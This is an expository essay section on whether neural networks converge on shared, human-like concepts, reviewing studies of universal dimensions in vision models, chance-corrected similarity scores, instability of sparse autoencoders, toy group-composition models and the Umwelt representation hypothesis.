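Most dimensions scored close to 0 on both measures, so most of what each network represents is specific to that network. A small group scored very high on both. When Chen and Bonner kept only the ten or even the five most universal dimensions of each trained network, its overall resemblance to the visual cortex did not fall and on average rose slightly.

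The correlations between how widely shared a dimension is and how well it matches the brain would be weak evidence on their own, because they are highest in the untrained networks. Networks with random weights share some dimensions because they all process photographs, and the more widely shared ones also match the brain a little better. However, brain similarity rises steeply for the most universal dimensions of the trained networks and stays low in the untrained ones.

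To find out what the shared dimensions encode, Chen and Bonner examined the 100 most universal dimensions from the last layer before the output in networks trained on different tasks. On a two-dimensional map of these dimensions, photographs formed clusters of people, animals, food and sports. The researchers also checked whether photographs with similar human-written captions had similar values on these dimensions. The rank correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions of the same layer and 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks, which mostly encoded broad gradients of brightness.

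This evidence passes several of the controls. The nine networks trained on different tasks included an object classifier, but others learned by solving picture jigsaws or judging how far a picture had been rotated, so shared labels can't explain a dimension found in most of them. Testing on held-out photographs prevents a flexible regression from scoring well by luck. One-to-one matching gave much the same trend as regression, so the result doesn't depend on mixing units.

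Chen and Bonner conclude that image statistics and random filters can't explain the shared dimensions. This holds for random filters, but their control doesn't cover a network that learns from image statistics, such as Passi and colleagues' eleven-layer network. Chen and Bonner leave open whether the shared dimensions come from efficient coding carried through many layers or from networks discovering the objects and materials in a scene.

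Colour and texture could also explain part of the 0.37 correlation with captions. Sports pictures often contain a lot of grass, and food pictures are often close-ups. The categories are broad too, so two networks could group the same images together as *animal* but separate dogs from wolves differently.

The study's weakest point is that, as Chen and Bonner say, the networks learned from shared training images. They report only a preliminary check with networks trained on different collections, such as faces, places and scenes with several objects. Those networks still shared some dimensions, and the shared dimensions again matched the brain best. The study is much better evidence than edge filters because it examines the layers where concepts should appear. Whether the shared dimensions reflect the world rather than the training images depends largely on that preliminary check.

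### Correcting similarity for chance

Other studies compare whole networks to test whether more capable ones represent data more similarly. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, even when one network learned from pictures and the other from text, because all of them approach the same model of reality. That would be striking support for natural abstractions. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two features of large networks inflate the similarity scores used as evidence for the hypothesis.

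The first is width, the number of units in a layer. A popular score called centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks rate the similarity of every pair of pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. With few pictures and many units, unrelated networks get a high score. If both layers contain nothing but independent random numbers, the linear version of the score comes out at roughly

r / (1 + r), where r = number of units / number of pictures

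With 1,024 pictures, that is about 0.5 if each network has 1,024 units and about 0.8 if each has 4,096. A wider network therefore looks more like every other network even if it has learned nothing.

Depth also inflates the score. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs of layers. If each pair had a 1% chance of passing a threshold by luck, and the pairs were independent, at least one would pass about 94% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but it still grows with depth.

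Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pictures for one network, so that its response to a dog might be paired with the other network's response to a bridge. They repeated the whole analysis on shuffled data 200 times, including the search for the best layer, and found the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. They counted real scores below this threshold as 0 and rescaled those above it so that perfect agreement was still 1. If the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.1.

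They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with accompanying texts. Before the correction, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and linear CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. A simpler score takes, for each picture, the ten nearest pictures according to one model and the ten nearest texts according to the other, and counts how many items the two lists share. By chance they would share about 1%. This score's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction.

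More capable models agree more on which things are alike, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues concluded that the agreement is local, meaning that it concerns each item's near neighbours. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this conclusion confuses two questions, because the local score ignored distances and the global scores did not. They built a global score that also ignores distances. It links all the items into one connected web with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. This agreement also survived the correction and generally grew with capability. When the lengths of the links had to match too, agreement weakened both locally and globally.

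The new score is less global than it sounds, because an item's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the shortest web, and such links make up at least half of the web. Still, both groups find the same contrast between relations and distances. That is fairly good news for concepts, since a category such as *dog* depends more on which things belong together than on exact distances. But the trend does not show what the neighbours have in common. Two models could both put a husky next to a sledge because both appear with snow.

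### What 162 vision networks share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) corrected for chance and looked directly at content. Bonner also worked on this study, so it is not a fully independent check on his earlier result, but it uses a different method.

The researchers showed 162 networks 22,248 pictures from the THINGS collection, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they computed the similarity of every pair of pictures from the last layer before the output, then broke this table of similarities into 50 dimensions. They allowed only non-negative values, which tends to make the dimensions easier to interpret. They then matched the dimensions of each pair of networks one to one and corrected the match for chance by shuffling the pictures.

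The resulting universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the analysis on the same network typically reached only 0.84, so the best dimensions achieved about 64% of the possible agreement. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored close to 0.

Online participants then looked at the 64 pictures that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what they had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, they saw a shared kind of object or concept, alone or together with a shared look. A measure that did not rely on their judgement gave a similar result. About 78% of the variation in the most universal tenth of dimensions was between kinds of object, while about 71% in the least universal tenth was between pictures of the same kind.

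This result is the closest match so far to what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. If networks converged on concepts that humans lack, many networks should share dimensions that nobody can interpret, and there were very few of these. But the pictures came from a list of human categories, which makes a non-human concept hard to notice. For example, if a network grouped things by how they would sound when dropped, people might well see no pattern in the pictures.

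The shared dimensions are also only part of each network's representation. Removing a model-specific dimension worsened the reconstruction of the similarity table about as much as removing a universal one. In Chen and Bonner's analysis, by contrast, universal dimensions tended to have the most variance. The apparent size of the shared part therefore depends on how one divides up the representation.

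Mahner and colleagues report that no single design choice explains universality, but some of their comparisons are too small to support this firmly. Among ten self-supervised networks, those that learned by comparing altered versions of pictures scored 1.76 standard deviations higher on universality than the others, a large difference, but not a significant one after correction for multiple tests. Their clearest result suggests that the training task matters. Among 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes shared the most dimensions, and those trained on purely two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise from a picture, shared the fewest. Even the best group averaged only 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 networks.

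So the training objective affects convergence on object concepts far more than convergence on first-layer filters. A network trained only to remove noise may have too narrow a task to need the concept of a chair, but then convergence depends on training tasks for which information about objects is useful.

### Different answers from the same data

Two well-known results seem to count against shared concepts, although neither concerns photographs. The first is about sparse autoencoders, the small networks that Gorton used to find hidden curve features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of these networks on the same signals from the same language model, varying only the random starting weights.

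Each autoencoder learned about 32,000 features from one layer of a small model, Pythia 160M. The researchers paired features across autoencoders to maximize their total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in the small model appeared in only one.

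Unmatched features were often easy to understand. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. A second run would therefore not necessarily find a feature that makes sense to a human reader.

This shows that the tool is unstable, not that networks disagree, because each comparison used only one network. The instability limits the tool's use for measuring agreement between networks. Even if two networks contained exactly the same features, more than half might appear unique if researchers examined each network with a separate autoencoder of this kind. The proportion depends on the settings. Autoencoders with an older type of activity penalty agreed more across runs, and larger ones agreed less.

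Training a single autoencoder on several networks at once avoids having to match separate dictionaries afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* takes this approach and reports concepts common to several vision models, along with some specific to each. But a method that has to describe every network with the same list of concepts favours whatever the networks have in common, so it needs its own baseline.

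Paulo and Belrose conclude more broadly that the features are one useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a list of what the network truly uses. If that also holds for better tools, it is a problem for the discrete version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because even one mind would have no single set of concepts to share.

The second result comes from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which studies group composition, an operation such as combining two shuffles or adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, a network can turn each number a into the angle 360° × ka/113 for some whole number k, add the angles and read off the answer. With k = 1, the numbers 50 and 80 become about 159° and 255°. Their sum is 414°, or 54° after a full turn, which is the angle for the correct answer, 17. With k = 2, every angle doubles and the answer is still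 right. There are 56 essentially different choices of k, and the task favours none of them.

The counterparts of k for other groups are called irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups and two network designs, with four training runs each, and concluded that every network used the same general method. But the representations varied from run to run. In 50 runs on the group of 120 ways to shuffle five objects, most networks used two representations and some used more, and they didn't always use the simplest ones by the researchers' measure of complexity. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a principle, and against strong universality, in which they share the features themselves.

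*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) later used the same set-up but attributed the networks' behaviour to a different algorithm, which works with subsets of the group called cosets. So researchers could disagree about what a tiny network computes even though they knew the task completely. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that the different-looking solutions for clock addition are versions of one abstract algorithm.

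A defender can take comfort from that, but almost any two systems that solve the same problem agree under some sufficiently general description, even if it is only "solves the problem". To make the hypothesis testable, researchers need to fix the level of description before they compare networks. For alignment, that level has to be concrete enough for a person to find the concept in a new network, and having to choose among 56 equivalent frequencies would make that harder.

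It is unclear how far results from these toy networks apply to concepts like "dog". Clock addition has exact symmetries that make many solutions equally good, and the visible world may have far fewer such symmetries. The result does show that networks trained in the same environment on the same task can learn different features when the problem has several equally good solutions.

### Photographs that people took

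People chose what to photograph and which pictures to collect for ImageNet and other datasets, so vision networks may converge on *dog* because they are all learning what people pay attention to.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the general point more hopefully. If the internal structure of networks mostly mirrors their data, then studying networks amounts to studying the data and whatever produced it. People produced the language data, which also weakens the comparisons between pictures and text. The language models never saw a photograph, but they learned from writers who see, and people wrote the texts that go with the pictures.

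Varying the training images helps only a little. Mahner and colleagues compared seven models with the same design and objective, each trained on a different collection of pictures and captions. The models' universality scores varied less than those of seven models drawn at random, but all the collections came from the web. In a smaller comparison of four networks that differed only in their training pictures, the one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, about half as much as those trained on varied objects. This is expected, since a network can hardly form a concept of a chair without seeing chairs.

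In another experiment, they tested nine networks that had received extra training to match human judgements of similarity, and found that this training had made eight of them more universal. If human concepts are the natural ones, then moving a network towards them should bring it closer to other networks. But the result would be the same if the 162 networks already lean towards human concepts because people designed them for human purposes. The researchers acknowledge that their set is biased towards systems for tasks that people find useful.

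In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that two systems agree to the extent that their senses, data, goals and limits overlap, and that we can explain this agreement without assuming a single best description of reality. In biology, an animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world it can sense and act on. A network that classifies dog breeds and one that identifies tumours detect different features, and neither is a worse model of the world.

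If every capable system is converging on the same representation, the features that networks do not share should be errors or noise. Their account instead predicts that these features differ in systematic ways, because systems adapt to their circumstances. The evidence from Mahner and colleagues is mixed. Most model-specific dimensions looked meaningless to people, which suggests noise, although a dimension that people cannot name may still be useful to a network. But these dimensions contributed as much as the universal ones to how each network represented the images, and how much networks shared depended systematically on their tasks.

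In the earlier calculation, the reader had a probability of 0.04 for A (features are arbitrary), 0.55 for B (the data fix only low-level features) and 0.41 for C (the data fix high-level ones too) after seeing the filters. If the shared object dimensions had a probability of 0.05 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.9 under C, seeing them would raise C to about 0.77. The dimensions would therefore favour C over B, which the filters could not do. But C has two versions, one in which the structure of the world fixes the concepts and one in which human choices about pictures do. If the two are equally likely beforehand and predict the shared dimensions equally well, each ends up at about 0.38, so the dimensions don't favour the first version, which the natural abstraction hypothesis needs.

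Training on video from cameras that nobody aimed would help separate the two versions, but the test pictures would also have to be ones nobody had sorted into categories. Mahner and colleagues suggest testing complex scenes and material of little human relevance next.

The distinction matters less for some alignment plans, because an AI trained on human text and photographs will learn whatever concepts those contain. It matters more if the AI later learns mostly from its own experiments or from other machines, because it might then drift away from concepts it once shared with people.

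### A learner that cannot see blue

Differences in the senses also raise the question of when disagreement between systems should count against the hypothesis. One critic imagines two systems that are alike except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. After both have explored the same world, the first has a concept of blue and the second does not. Most defenders would say that this difference comes from the cameras and is not evidence against the hypothesis.

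The critic worries that defenders of the hypothesis could excuse every other failure in a similar way, by saying that the learner had never met the thing, had too little memory or had no use for the concept. If the hypothesis covers only systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that similar systems learn similar concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that two agents make the same predictions about the same parts of the world. A colour camera and a black-and-white one don't deliver the same observations, so the theorem doesn't apply to blue, and the missing concept is not a counterexample. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an AI with unfamiliar sensors will share our concepts, or that we will share its. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, as Bosch and colleagues point out, so some of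 the distinctions a bee relies on are invisible to us.

Blue is also a weak candidate for a natural abstraction, because wavelengths vary continuously, like the orientations of edge filters, and people could put the border between blue and green in many places. A *dog* is a better test because the evidence for it comes through several senses. Its shape is recognizable in a black-and-white picture, and it can also be heard, smelled and touched. Bosch and colleagues allow that all animals may share some basic features, and mention solid objects that block the way, which sight, touch, whiskers and echoes can all reveal. A concept that several senses support independently is less likely to be an accident of any one of them.

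When systems have different concepts because they have different goals, the difference is harder for a defender of the hypothesis to explain away. Two robots could work in the same kitchen with identical cameras, yet the one that sorts recycling would divide objects into glass, metal and paper, while the one that lays the table would divide them into cups, plates and cutlery. A defender can answer that both divisions are natural and that narrow systems use different parts of a common stock of concepts. The hypothesis then still has some content, because it rules out a third robot that sorts objects by an arbitrary mixture of the two divisions and does just as well at a wide range of tasks.

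It also suggests a test that separates a missing concept from an alien one. If the table-laying robot can easily learn natural abstractions, it should learn *glass* from a handful of examples, as a person does with snow. Researchers could test vision networks the same way by removing every dog from the training pictures, then measuring how many examples the trained network needs to tell dogs from other animals. If it needs five, it lacked the concept only because it had seen no dogs. If a network with broad experience and the same information needed thousands, yet immediately learned a category that mixed dogs with doormats, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.
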